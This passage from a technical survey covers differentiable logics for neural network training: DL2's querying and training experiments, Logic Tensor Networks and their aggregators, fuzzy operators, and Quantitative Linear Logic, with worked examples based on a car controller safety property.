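The theorem is more useful for DL2's other purpose, querying, where the weights stay fixed and the optimiser changes the input. In a query, the unknown follows the word "find" and the conditions follow "where". One example is a search for a colour image that a classifier labels as a truck, with every pixel within 25 of its value in a given picture of a deer, on a scale of 0 to 255. DL2 translates the conditions into a loss and minimises it until it reaches zero or time runs out. If the loss reaches zero, the input satisfies the conditions, apart from rounding, but a failed search does not show that no such input exists. To simplify the loss, DL2 passes simple limits on the unknown directly to the optimiser, which in the deer query removes 6,144 comparisons and leaves 11 terms. Fischer and colleagues tested 18 kinds of query on networks for up to five image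 collections, with a limit of two minutes each. Most searches succeeded, usually within 40 seconds. Among the hardest were searches for a misclassified image close to a given photograph from ImageNet, a collection of large photographs, where one kind of query succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts.

### The 2019 training experiments

For most of their training experiments, Fischer and colleagues report prediction accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly, and constraint accuracy, the share of test cases in which the logical condition holds.

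The first DL2 experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 groups, such as people or trees. It used 20% of the training images with labels, 60% without labels and the rest for validation. The condition required each group's total probability to be either below a small ε or above 1 − ε. Since the probabilities add up to 1, a network that satisfies this condition must assign nearly all of the probability to one group. If ε is negligible, a group with probability p contributes about p(1 − p) to the loss, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. The condition does not specify which group is correct, so the network has to learn that from the labelled images.

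Training with this loss on the unlabelled images raised constraint accuracy from 74.80% to 90.85% and prediction accuracy from 45.20% to 47.40%. Li and colleagues later ran a similar test with 10,000 labelled and 30,000 unlabelled images. DL2 raised constraint satisfaction from 48.5% to 78.4% on one network design and from 39.7% to 62.2% on another. On VGG16, the design used in the original experiment, DL2 lowered constraint satisfaction from 63.0% to 31.2%. The two tests used different data splits and possibly different tolerances, but the benefit evidently depends on the set-up.

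The second experiment used no labels at all. The network received a graph of 15 points joined by edges and had to return each point's distance from a source, counted in edges. The DL2 loss encoded four conditions:

- The source has distance 0.
- No distance is negative.
- No point is more than one step further away than any of its neighbours.
- Every point except the source is exactly one step further away than some neighbour.

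Together these conditions determine the answer. The third prevents any distance from being too large, because distances can grow by at most one per edge along the shortest path. The fourth prevents any from being too small, because one can always step to a neighbour whose distance is lower by one until reaching the source. (The printed formula demands the fourth condition of only one point, presumably by mistake.)

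After training on 300 random graphs, the network had a mean squared error of 0.1030 on the test graphs, close to the 0.0895 of a network trained on the correct distances. A baseline that always answered 1 had an error of 0.6680. The task suits DL2 unusually well because its logical rules determine every answer, which is true of few tasks. Li and colleagues tried a harder version in which edges had different lengths and the rules required only that distances be symmetric and that detours never be shorter than the direct distance. DL2 raised satisfaction of these rules from 43.9% to 65.3%, but the mean squared error rose from 8.90 to 14.21.

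The third set of experiments added logical conditions to ordinary training with labels. Some conditions concerned only images in the data, while others covered every valid image in a region around them. Besides robustness and Lipschitz robustness, Fischer and colleagues tested a "similar classes" condition, under which a picture of a car, for example, must score higher for "truck" than for "dog". A "blending" condition applied to points on the line between two similar images with different labels, and required the network's probabilities to change in step with the position on that line. The results, in per cent, were:

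| Condition | Prediction accuracy, ordinary training | Prediction accuracy, DL2 | Constraint accuracy, ordinary training | Constraint accuracy, DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: robustness, data only | 92.33 | 88.13 | 94.50 | 98.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST: robustness, region | 92.56 | 92.93 | 0.00 | 99.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST: Lipschitz, data only | 92.66 | 89.08 | 5.62 | 99.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST: Lipschitz, region | 92.79 | 81.10 | 0.00 | 98.64 |
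| Fashion-MNIST: blending, line | 88.58 | 87.77 | 21.24 | 53.16 |
| CIFAR-10: similar classes, data only | 91.69 | 91.91 | 93.67 | 99.68 |
| CIFAR-10: similar classes, region | 91.89 | 88.99 | 50.47 | 99.42 |

When a condition concerns only the data, constraint accuracy can be measured simply by evaluating the formula on test images, but a condition over a region requires a search for violations. Fischer and colleagues do not specify the search they used for these measurements, although their training used PGD and took roughly ten times as long as usual. They report no proofs, so the figures for regions are best read as how often an attack failed to find a violation. The results may also be slightly too high, because each comes from the training round, among the last 25, with the highest product of the two accuracies.

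Some of the gains are small because ordinary training left little room for improvement. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) reports that it already met the data-only conditions for robustness and class similarity in more than 90% of cases. Among the data-only conditions, only the Lipschitz one improved greatly.

The Lipschitz condition over a region lowered prediction accuracy the most, from 92.79% to 81.10% on Fashion-MNIST. A network that gives every image the same scores would satisfy this condition perfectly, so the logical loss competes with the task loss. Fischer and colleagues suspect a general conflict between robustness and accuracy. However, the same kind of condition lowered accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with different limits on how fast the scores could change.

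The result for robustness over a region is hard to interpret, although it looks like the best in the table, with a constraint accuracy of 99.91% and no loss of prediction accuracy. The paper defines the condition as a log-probability above a threshold and lists the threshold as 0.52, which is impossible because a log-probability is never above zero. If the test instead required the correct label's probability to exceed 0.52, every image that passed would also be classified correctly, because each image lies in its own region. Constraint accuracy then could not be higher than the prediction accuracy of 92.93%. The test may have used the network's own answer as the label, or it may have applied the threshold to the raw score, as another example in the paper does. If it used the raw score, passing would not show that the labels were stable, as with strong classification robustness.

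## Translating the property into degrees of truth with Logic Tensor Networks

The size of a DL2 loss depends on the units of the specification, so the same violation produces a larger loss in feet than in metres. Logic Tensor Networks instead give every formula a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and the network is trained to raise it. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) introduced the method in *Logic Tensor Networks* for learning relations between objects, such as friendships between people. A longer paper with the same title, by Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2022), describes the version that later work builds on.

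### Real Logic

Both papers use Real Logic, a first-order logic in which every symbol stands for numbers or for a calculation on numbers. The link between a symbol and its numbers is the symbol's grounding:

- A constant names one object and becomes a list of numbers, such as the pair of readings (1, 0.5). The numbers can be fixed or learned.
- A variable becomes a finite list of objects, such as 64 pairs of readings.
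- A function becomes a calculation that returns an object. For the car, it could compute the predicted position s from two readings and the controller's output.
- A predicate becomes a calculation that returns a degree of truth. It can be a fixed formula or a trainable network.
- "And", "or", "not" and "if" become arithmetic on degrees of truth, known as fuzzy operators.
- "For all" and "there exists" become averages over the objects in a variable's list.

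Badreddine and colleagues translate "not a" as 1 − a, "a and b" as ab, "a or b" as a + b − ab, and "if a then b" as 1 − a + ab. For example, if a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, "a and b" has a truth value of 0.72 and "if a then b" has one of 0.82.

The car's property needs a predicate for "s lies in the permitted band". One choice is:

Safe(s) = sigmoid(10(1.25 − |s|)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This gives a truth value of about 1.0 at s = 0, 0.924 at s = 1.0, 0.5 at the edge of the band and 0.182 at s = 1.4. Unlike the DL2 loss, it still has a slope when the property holds. At s = 1.24, just inside the band, the truth value is only 0.525, so training continues to move the car towards the centre line.

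However, the sigmoid flattens out for large violations, so the worst errors have almost no influence on the weights. At s = 1.4 the truth value changes by about 1.5 per unit of s, but at s = 3, the edge of the road, it changes by only 0.00000025. Replacing the factor 10 with 1 would restore a usable slope at the edge, but a car exactly on the centre line would then have a truth value of only 0.777.

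### How "for all" treats one unsafe case

For n objects with truth values a₁ to aₙ, the "for all" aggregator is 1 minus the p-mean of the errors:

for all = 1 − (((1 − a₁)^p + … + (1 − aₙ)^p) / n)^(1/p)

The engineer chooses p, which must be at least 1. For three pairs of readings with s equal to 1.0, 0 and 1.4, the errors are 0.076, 0 and 0.818. At p = 2, the squared errors add up to 0.674. Their mean is 0.225, and the square root of that is 0.474, so the truth value of "for all" is 1 − 0.474 = 0.526. At p = 1, the formula gives the average of the truth values. As p grows, the result approaches the lowest truth value.

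| Batch | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 6 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1.0, 0 and 1.4 | 0.702 | 0.526 | 0.319 | 0.182 |
| s = 0 at 999 pairs, 1.4 at one pair | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.741 | 0.182 |
| s = 1.0 at all 1,000 pairs | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.924 |

The controller in the second row violates the property once, and the one in the third row never does. At p = 2 the unsafe controller scores higher, so training would push the network towards it. With 1,000 pairs, a p of 3 is enough for the safe controller to score higher, but with a million pairs p would have to be almost 6. Badreddine and colleagues acknowledge that "for all" means "for some" when p is low and "for most" when p is higher.

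When p is large, each training step depends almost entirely on the example with the largest error, which may be mislabelled or unusual. The influence of each truth value on the score is proportional to its error raised to the power p − 1. In the batch of three, the unsafe case has about 11 times the influence of the case at s = 1.0 when p = 2, and about 145,000 times when p = 6. The preprint of the 2022 paper, *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), warns that optimisers focused on outliers generalise poorly and tend to get stuck. Its experiments mostly use p = 2 for training and a stricter p = 5 for questions about the trained network.

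### From a knowledge base to a loss

A knowledge base is a set of formulas, including formulas that represent the data. The car's knowledge base could contain the safety property and a formula stating that, for every pair of readings in a data set, the controller's output is close to the recorded correction. A second aggregator, usually the same p-mean, combines the truth values of all formulas into one satisfaction score, and the loss is 1 minus that score. If the safety property has a truth value of 0.526 and the data formula has 0.9, the satisfaction score at p = 2 is 0.657 and the loss is 0.343.

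Unlike DL2 and Vehicle, Logic Tensor Networks use one score for both the data and the property, so the balance between data and property depends on p and on the number of formulas in the knowledge base.

Such a score can be computed even for a knowledge base that contradicts itself. *Logic Tensor Networks* illustrates this with 14 people, some of whom smoke. One rule is that smokers get cancer, but the facts list two smokers, f and g, as free of it. Another rule is that friends of smokers smoke, which many of the facts contradict. Training produced a compromise that slightly altered the facts about f and g and only partly satisfied the rule about friends. Such a compromise is sensible when all the knowledge is uncertain, but it is a serious weakness for a safety rule, because recorded corrections from a careless driver could outweigh the requirement to stay on the road.

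### In what sense the logic becomes an architecture

In the 2016 version, the logic largely determined the shape of the network. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez computed every predicate with the same kind of tensor layer:

P(v) = sigmoid(uᵀ tanh(vᵀWv + Vv + B))

Here v is the list of numbers describing the objects. W is a stack of weight matrices that multiply pairs of those numbers, V weights them individually, B adds constants, and u combines the results into one number. For a rule such as "if P(x, y) then A(y)", the program connected a layer for P and a layer for A to a step that computed "not P or A". Training adjusted the weights of both layers together to increase the rule's degree of truth.

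The 2022 version accepts any network whose output lies between 0 and 1, including an ordinary image classifier. The formula still determines how the networks are connected, so if a user defines a predicate as "(Q and R) or S", the program links the networks for Q, R and S in that pattern.

In this sense the method compiles logic into an architecture, but in the car example the connections that the property adds only compute the score. The controller runs without them on the road, so it can still return an unsafe correction. A constraint layer, by contrast, stays in the network after training.

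### A finite "for all"

Because a variable stands for a finite list, "for all" covers only the objects in that list. In training, the list is usually a small batch from the data set, which leaves the same gaps between readings as ordinary training.

To use the method for a safety property, an engineer would have to search the whole region for the worst readings, as with DL2, and judge success by the lowest truth value rather than the average. With the predicate above, the property holds at a pair of readings exactly when Safe(s) exceeds 0.5. Showing that it holds across the whole region would take a verifier or a proven limit on how fast s can change between the tested points.

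### Guarded quantifiers

A guarded quantifier restricts "for all" to objects that meet a condition, as in "for all pairs of readings in the region, Safe(s)". In classical logic, this means the same as "for all pairs, if the pair is in the region, then Safe(s)". In Real Logic, their scores can differ because every object outside the region makes the "if" statement fully true and raises the average. Suppose we add seven pairs outside the region to the batch of three above. At p = 2, the guarded formula still scores 0.526, but the "if" version scores 0.740.

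Badreddine and colleagues evaluate the guard as either true or false, so no gradient passes through it. This could help with the failure that Li and colleagues found in DL2, where a network satisfied an "if" rule by making its first part false. If that part were a guard, the rule itself would not push the network to make it false.

Guards also carry a risk, because "for all" returns 1 if no object in the batch meets the condition. A rule about an intruder directly ahead of an aircraft would then score perfectly on every batch without such an encounter.

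### Querying a trained network

After training, a user can query the truth value of any formula, including one that was not in the knowledge base. *Logic Tensor Networks* demonstrates this on measurements of 200 crabs. The knowledge base included rules that no crab is both blue and orange and that no crab is both male and female. During training, the truth value of "every blue crab is not orange" rose, and the truth value of "every blue crab is male" fell.

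Users can also evaluate a formula on new objects and get a separate truth value for each. For safety, these values are more useful than the combined score because a single unsafe case remains visible, but they cover only the objects supplied.

Determining whether a formula follows from the knowledge base is harder, and checking a few trained networks can give the wrong answer. In one example, the knowledge base contains only "A or B", and the question is whether A follows. Ten training runs all made both A and B true, which wrongly suggests that A follows. A search that lowered the truth of A while keeping the knowledge base satisfied found the counterexample, in which A is false and B is true. This search varies the learned meanings of the symbols, whereas a DL2 query can search for an input on which a fixed network fails.

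### Learning digits from sums

The best-known experiment in *Logic Tensor Networks* uses pairs of handwritten numbers labelled only with their sum. The rule states that, for each pair, there exist digits that add up to the given sum and match the images. A guard limits the candidates: for a sum of 3 they are 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. The network therefore has to learn to recognise digits without ever seeing a digit's label. The results, as the percentage of sums that were correct, were:

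| Task and training examples | Ordinary network | Logic Tensor Networks | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers, 30,000 | 95.95 | 98.04 | 97.20 |
| One-digit numbers, 3,000 | 70.59 | 93.49 | 92.18 |
| Two-digit numbers, 15,000 | 47.19 | 95.37 | 95.16 |
| Two-digit numbers, 1,500 | 2.07 | 88.21 | 87.21 |

The rule of addition made a large difference when data were scarce. However, the first two columns average the best 10 of 15 runs, because about one run in five got stuck at the start. *logLTN* (Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger, 2023) later repeated the two-digit task and averaged all five runs. With p = 2, accuracy was 62.77% for 1,500 examples and 80.34% for 15,000, and it varied widely between runs. With p = 6, it was 30.51% for the smaller set and 95.12% for the larger one. The best p therefore depends on the amount of data, and a strict "for all" can make learning from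 few examples much less reliable.

### The log-space variant

*logLTN* replaces truth values with their logarithms. "And" becomes addition, and "for all" becomes the average of the logarithms, which needs no choice of p. "Or" and "there exists" use a smooth version of the maximum. For the car's batch of three, the average logarithm is −0.593, which corresponds to a truth value of 0.552.

The change fixes the flat sigmoid. At s = 3, the logarithm of Safe(s) changes by about 10 per unit of s, so a car at the edge of the road again strongly influences training. But averages can still hide violations. In the batch with one violation among 1,000 pairs, "for all" has a truth value of 0.998, even higher than the 0.974 at p = 2.

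Averaging the logarithms instead of adding them prevents rules about many objects from outweighing rules about few. In one test, a network had to sort 801 samples of gene activity into five clusters. Agreement with the true cancer types, where 1 is perfect, was 0.36 with sums and 0.71 with averages. A closely related version that also used sums had failed to satisfy the rule that no cluster may be empty, which applied to only five objects.

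On the addition task, *logLTN* reached 88.29% and 95.61% without the unstable runs. A larger test used photographs in which the network had to name objects and decide which were parts of others. It had labels for only 5% of the training data, plus 57 logical rules such as "a cap can only be part of a bottle". The results were:

| Version of "for all" | Part-of score (%) | Object accuracy (%) | Rule violations |
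|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | 18.62 | 1.90 | 1,196 |
| p = 6 | 64.85 | 34.53 | 24,325 |
| Sum of logarithms | 71.38 | 53.40 | 16,313 |
| Average of logarithms (*logLTN*) | 69.57 | 55.54 | 10,708 |

The network trained with p = 2 broke the fewest rules but was useless. Badreddine and colleagues found that it assigned every object to types with very few rules, such as "background", and predicted that no object was part of another. The 57 rules outnumbered the three formulas for labelled data, so the aggregator treated those three formulas as outliers.

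### Recent applications

De Santis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring*, apply Logic Tensor Networks to records of hospital cases, loan applications and traffic fines. The networks predict an outcome, such as whether a patient with sepsis will need intensive care, and each knowledge base contains six rules. An illustrative rule states that patients over 60 who do not receive antibiotics within two hours of surgery will have complications. The table gives prediction accuracy in per cent for a Transformer, a common type of network for sequences, trained in three ways:

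| Records | Ordinary training | Logic Tensor Networks, no rules | Logic Tensor Networks, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 81.53 | 80.31 | 93.15 |
| Loans, 2012 | 58.80 | 60.33 | 64.66 |
| Loans, 2017 | 69.22 | 75.07 | 76.99 |
| Fines | 78.26 | 77.09 | 80.20 |

The rules clearly helped on the sepsis records. On the 2017 loans, about three quarters of the gain appeared without any rules, so that share came from the different loss. The test also favoured the method, because De Santis and colleagues deliberately included cases whose outcomes agreed with the rules. They also report high compliance, meaning that predictions usually obeyed the rules that applied. This compliance concerns what a network predicts about a patient and does not show that any treatment is safe.

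Their translation into logic shows how easily a specification's meaning can change. The rule "if a review of the medical history occurs, an examination should follow" becomes "for all patients, a review occurs and an examination comes next" in first-order logic. Because "and" has replaced "if", a patient without a review now violates the rule.

Fairness rules can be written in the same format. *Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which Benedikt Wagner and d'Avila Garcez added formulas requiring equal treatment of a protected and an unprotected group. It reports that accuracy was better on three popular data sets even with some of these constraints. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes such constraints as "satisfied by design", which is too strong a claim for a method that maximises an average. A rule that similar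 people should receive similar predictions is meant to protect each person, but the average can be high even when a few people are treated unfairly.

*Logic Tensor Network-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network* (2026) reports that, on simple artificial patterns and MNIST digits, adding logical rules to an image generator made its samples follow those rules more often.

Control requires rules about time, such as "never enter a dangerous area". *Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) extends the framework to such rules, while *sLTN* (2026), by Davide Rinaldi and Luciano Serafini, lets formulas describe how data are structured. In the related *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), Chevallier, Smola and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify a loss for rules about finite sequences of events and generated the training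 code automatically. Their proofs, like Vehicle's, cover the translation but not the outcome of training.

*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) reports preliminary results from another related method, in which a policy trained with such a loss can still fail to satisfy the rule in about half of its runs. The task was to move through a grid without ever entering a cell containing a bomb. A small weight on the logical loss did not help, while a large one raised the share of runs that satisfied the rule from 35.3% to 49.9%.

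## Choosing how "and", "or" and "if" become arithmetic

DL2 translates "and" by adding losses, while Logic Tensor Networks usually multiply degrees of truth. Both are possible because logic fixes the value of "a and b" only when each part is completely true or completely false, and many formulas agree on those cases but differ in between. Training uses the values in between, so the choice of formula determines which conditions gradient descent improves.

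### Six logics compared

In a fuzzy logic, "and" is a t-norm, a function T that combines two degrees of truth. The order and grouping of the inputs don't affect the result, raising an input never lowers the result, and T(a, 1) = a. The value of "a or b" is 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager logic use different t-norms.

In 2020, Peter Varnai and Dimos Dimarogonas proposed a different arithmetic for controllers that learn tasks written in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a language for requirements over time. Later papers use the name "STL" for this arithmetic of "and", "or" and "not", without the rules about time. Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) followed in 2026.

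| Logic | Range of values | a and b | a or b | Slopes of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0 to 1, with 1 true | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 for the lower part, 0 for the other |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 to 1, with 1 true | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 for both parts if a + b > 1, 0 for both if a + b < 1 |
| Product | 0 to 1, with 1 true | ab | a + b − ab | b for a, and a for b |
| Yager | 0 to 1, with 1 true | max(1 − ((1 − a)^r + (1 − b)^r)^(1/r), 0) | min((a^r + b^r)^(1/r), 1) | 0 for both parts when both are low |
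| STL | All numbers, true above 0 | Close to the lower part (formula below) | −(−a and −b) | Positive for both parts when they are equal |
| QLL | All numbers, true at 0 or below | (1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) | −(1/p) log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)) | Positive for both parts, adding up to 1 |

The logarithms are natural, and the engineer chooses r, p and STL's parameter ν. For STL's "and", let m be the lowest of the values aᵢ, and let dᵢ = (aᵢ − m)/m. The value is then:

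- if m > 0: the sum of aᵢe^(−νdᵢ), divided by the sum of e^(−νdᵢ)
- if m < 0: m times the sum of e^((1 + ν)dᵢ), divided by the sum of e^(νdᵢ)
- if m = 0: 0

When m is positive, this is a weighted average that favours the lowest value. As ν grows, the result approaches the minimum.

Suppose one condition is true to degree 0.4 and another to degree 0.5. Under Gödel logic, their conjunction takes the lower value, 0.4, so only the first condition receives a gradient. Training improves that condition until it overtakes the second, then switches to the second.

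Under Łukasiewicz logic, 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 is negative, so the formula returns 0 and both slopes are 0. Gradient descent then has no slope to follow to improve the conjunction, even though it is as false as it can be. The problem is worse for longer conjunctions. With ten conditions, the value reaches 0 once their average degree of truth falls to 0.9.

Product logic gives 0.2, with a slope of 0.5 for the first condition and 0.4 for the second, so the weaker condition has slightly more influence on training. The slopes shrink when there are many conditions. If twenty conditions each have the value 0.5, the slope for each is 0.5 to the power 19, or about 0.000002. Working with logarithms, as *logLTN* does, avoids this.

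Yager logic equals Łukasiewicz logic at r = 1 and approaches Gödel logic as r grows. At r = 2, it gives 0.219 for the same two conditions, with slopes of 0.77 and 0.64. But if their truth values are 0.2 and 0.3, the result and both slopes are 0.

### Why no formula has every desirable property

Three properties would make a conjunction convenient for both logic and training:

- Idempotence: "a and a" has the same value as a, so repeating a condition changes nothing.
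- Associativity: "(a and b) and c" has the same value as "a and (b and c)", so brackets do not matter.
- Shadow-lifting: improving any one part always improves the value of the whole.

Gödel's minimum lacks shadow-lifting. Raising the second condition from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves the conjunction at 0.4, because the first condition overshadows it.

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no operation on two real numbers can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once. A short argument shows why. Write a∘b for the operation, and suppose that it has all three properties. For two different numbers a and b, associativity and then idempotence give:

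a∘(a∘b) = (a∘a)∘b = a∘b

Combining a with a∘b therefore gives the same result as combining a with b. Under shadow-lifting, a change in the second part always changes the result, so a∘b must equal b. Similarly, (a∘b)∘b = a∘(b∘b) = a∘b, so a∘b must also equal a. This makes a equal to b, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

Every differentiable logic therefore gives up at least one of the three:

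| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Łukasiewicz | No | Yes | No |
| Yager | No | Yes | No |
| Product | No | Yes | Yes |
| DL2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| STL | Yes | No | Where all parts are equal |
| QLL | No, but off by only a constant | Yes | Yes |

Without associativity, the result of combining conditions can depend on how they are grouped, as it does with averaging. Averaging 0 and 1 and then averaging the result with 0 gives 0.25, but averaging 0 and 0 and then averaging the result with 1 gives 0.5. STL has a similar problem, so a tool has to give it all the conditions as one list. If the tool combined them in pairs, the loss would depend on the grouping.

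STL's entry for shadow-lifting needs a qualification because STL meets only the weaker definition used by Affeldt and colleagues, which requires positive slopes only where all parts have the same non-zero value. There, STL has a slope of 1/n for each of n parts. Elsewhere, improving one part can make the whole worse. With ν = 5, for example, the values −1 and −0.7 combine to −0.953, but raising the −0.7 to 0 lowers the result to −0.996. In their 2026 comparison of differentiable logics, Flinkow and colleagues observe that STL's gradient can differ considerably from that of an exact maximum or minimum, and suggest this as a reason why STL did worse than QLL.

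The impossibility result also holds under the weaker definition, as long as the operation is differentiable. For a fixed a, the function g(t) = a∘t satisfies g(g(t)) = g(t) by the first equation above. Since g(a) = a, the slope of g at t = a equals its own square, so it must be 0 or 1. Shadow-lifting rules out 0, so the slope is 1, and the slope for the other part is 1 for the same reason. The two slopes therefore add up to 2, but idempotence requires them to add up to 1, because t∘t = t rises at a rate of 1.

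### What the Rocq formalisation checked

These proofs are easy to get wrong on paper, especially for STL. Affeldt and colleagues encoded DL2, STL and the four fuzzy logics in one language inside the proof assistant Rocq. They then proved which logical laws each one obeys, and that product logic, DL2 and STL satisfy the weaker form of shadow-lifting.

Proving shadow-lifting for product logic and DL2 takes a line of calculus. STL's formula has separate cases for a positive and a negative minimum, and Varnai and Dimarogonas had sketched a proof only for the positive one. Affeldt and colleagues proved the negative case. The argument needs L'Hôpital's rule, a standard theorem about limits of fractions, which they first had to add to Rocq's mathematical library. They also proved that as ν grows, STL's conjunction approaches the minimum, which is associative but lacks shadow-lifting.

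The work also exposed an error in the team's earlier proofs on paper. Fuzzy logics must rescale every comparison, such as "s is at most 1.25", to a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The team had thought the rescaling was obviously correct and had not proved that the results stayed in this range. The formal proof revealed mistakes, which they fixed.

The arguments that Gödel, Łukasiewicz and Yager logic lack shadow-lifting are only on paper and are not part of the formalisation. The formalised language has no "for all" over inputs. The formalisation also leaves out QLL, although Capucci and colleagues credit Janis Bailitis with formalising QLL separately in Rocq.

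Affeldt and colleagues consider product logic and DL2 the most promising of the logics they studied, because both have shadow-lifting, good algebraic properties and a sound proof system. Their criteria do not cover the practical faults of DL2's "or", such as its sensitivity to the scale of the scores.

### "If" and "not" are harder than "and"

Traditional Gödel and product logic define "not a" as 1 if a is exactly 0, and 0 otherwise. This function has no useful slope, and it breaks the rule that two negations cancel out. "Not 0.5" is 0, so "not not 0.5" is 1. Training systems generally use 1 − a instead, even though it comes from a different logic.

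*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares two main families of formulas for "if a then c". An S-implication translates it as "not a, or c". An R-implication gives it the highest truth value that a statement b can have without making "a and b" truer than c. This value is 1 whenever c is at least as true as a.

One example is the rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. Given a picture of two objects, a network assigns 0.9 to the first being a chair and 0.95 to the second being part of the first. It assigns the second object 0.5 for "cushion" and 0.1 for "armrest". In product logic, the "if" part of the rule is then 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the "then" part is 0.5 + 0.1 − (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55.

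The rule covers every pair of objects, including the chair paired with itself. The network gives only 0.001 to the chair being part of itself, and 0.05 each to its being a cushion or an armrest. For this pair, the "if" part is 0.0009 and the "then" part is 0.0975. The slopes are:

| Translation of "if a then c" | Second object as part of the chair: slopes for a, c | Chair as part of itself: slopes for a, c |
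|---|---|---|
| Gödel S-implication: max(1 − a, c) | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Product S-implication: 1 − a + ac | −0.45, 0.855 | −0.90, 0.0009 |
| Łukasiewicz, both families: min(1 − a + c, 1) | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gödel R-implication: 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Product R-implication: 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | −0.75, 1.17 | 0, 0 |

For the second object, the product S-implication has a sensible effect, mainly raising the truth value of "cushion or armrest". For the chair paired with itself, almost the whole gradient lowers the truth value of the "if" part, which is already nearly false. A picture with many objects contains far more pairs like this than pairs in which one object is part of the other. Together, their gradients can train the network to avoid predicting "chair" and "part of" at all.

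Van Krieken and colleagues found a strong imbalance of this kind between the gradients for the two parts of an implication, similar to the failure with upside-down nines that Li and colleagues found in DL2. The R-implications avoid the problem for the irrelevant pair because both slopes are 0. But, like DL2's loss, their slopes are also 0 when a rule is only just satisfied.

To reduce the imbalance, van Krieken and colleagues introduced a family of formulas called sigmoidal implications. They also tested combinations of operators on a task where only some of the data was labelled. The largest improvements came from mixing operators from different logics that together break the usual logical laws. They concluded that many fuzzy operators, including some of the best known, are highly unsuitable for training. Choosing each operator for its slopes may therefore give better results than choosing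 a whole logic for its elegance.

### Quantitative Linear Logic

QLL is designed to keep both the logical laws and the useful slopes. Losses in machine learning are normally added together, as errors on separate examples are, so QLL builds on a logic in which addition already has a meaning. This is linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Linear logic treats a statement as a resource that a proof cannot copy or discard freely, so "a and a" may differ from a.

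Linear logic has two kinds of "and". One combines independent statements, and QLL translates it as addition. The other combines statements that share the same context, and its usual translation for losses is the maximum, because a conjunction is as badly violated as its worst part. The maximum lacks shadow-lifting, so QLL replaces it with a smooth version, known as log-sum-exp:

a and b = (1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

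a or b = −(1/p) log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

Flinkow and colleagues train with these two formulas. As the hardness p grows, "and" approaches the maximum and "or" approaches the minimum. Lower values are truer, as in DL2, but QLL values can also be negative, and a negative value measures the margin by which a condition holds.

For the car controller, the property consists of two comparisons, with the values s − 1.25 and −1.25 − s. At s = 1.4, these are 0.15 and −2.65. With p = 5:

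(1/5) log(e^(0.75) + e^(−13.25)) ≈ 0.15

This is the same as the DL2 loss. At s = 1.0, where the property holds, the comparisons have the values −0.25 and −2.25, and the result is about −0.25. The slope with respect to s is still very close to 1, whereas DL2's loss and slope are both 0 there. Training with QLL therefore keeps moving the car towards the centre line, where the value reaches its minimum of −1.11. How much this helps or harms the driving depends on the weight of the logical loss.

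The slope for each part of an "and" is that part's share of the sum inside the logarithm. If two conditions are violated by 0.3 and 0.1, their slopes at p = 5 are 0.73 and 0.27, so training reduces both violations but puts more weight on the larger one. Shadow-lifting guarantees only that the smaller slope is positive. With violations of 2 and 0.1, the smaller slope is about 0.00007, which is too small to be useful in practice.

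QLL is not idempotent, but repeating a condition only adds a constant, (log 2)/p, or 0.139 at p = 5. If the car's specification lists "s < 1.25" twice, the value at s = 1.4 rises from 0.15 to 0.289 while its slope stays at 1. In DL2 the slope would double. However, if two different conditions are equally violated and one is listed twice, the repeated one gets two thirds of the gradient instead of half.

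QLL translates "if a then b" as b − a. Its slopes are always −1 and 1, so they never vanish or become unbalanced. However, the formula means "b is at least as true as a", which is not what most engineers mean by "if". For example, if a is −2 and b is −1, both statements are true, but the implication is 1, which counts as false. Flinkow and colleagues use this implication mainly to compare scores, where its meaning is the right one, but it is still easy to reverse. Two of their printed formulas require a high score for the correct label, but one puts that score before the arrow and the other puts it after, so one of them must be the wrong way round.

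### What a score at or below zero guarantees

For a conjunction, a QLL value of 0 or less guarantees that both parts hold. Both exponentials are positive, so their sum is larger than either one:

e^(pa) + e^(pb) > e^(pa), and therefore (1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) > a

The same holds for b. If the whole is at most 0, then a and b must both be below 0. The test is slightly too strict, which is better for a safety property than being too lenient. With n conditions, the value can exceed that of the worst condition by up to (log n)/p. At p = 5, ten conditions that each hold with a margin of 0.4 score 0.06, which wrongly suggests a violation.

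A disjunction errs in the dangerous direction, since its value is always lower than that of its best part. If both parts are violated by 0.1, then at p = 5:

−(1/5) log(e^(−0.5) + e^(−0.5)) = 0.1 − 0.139 ≈ −0.04

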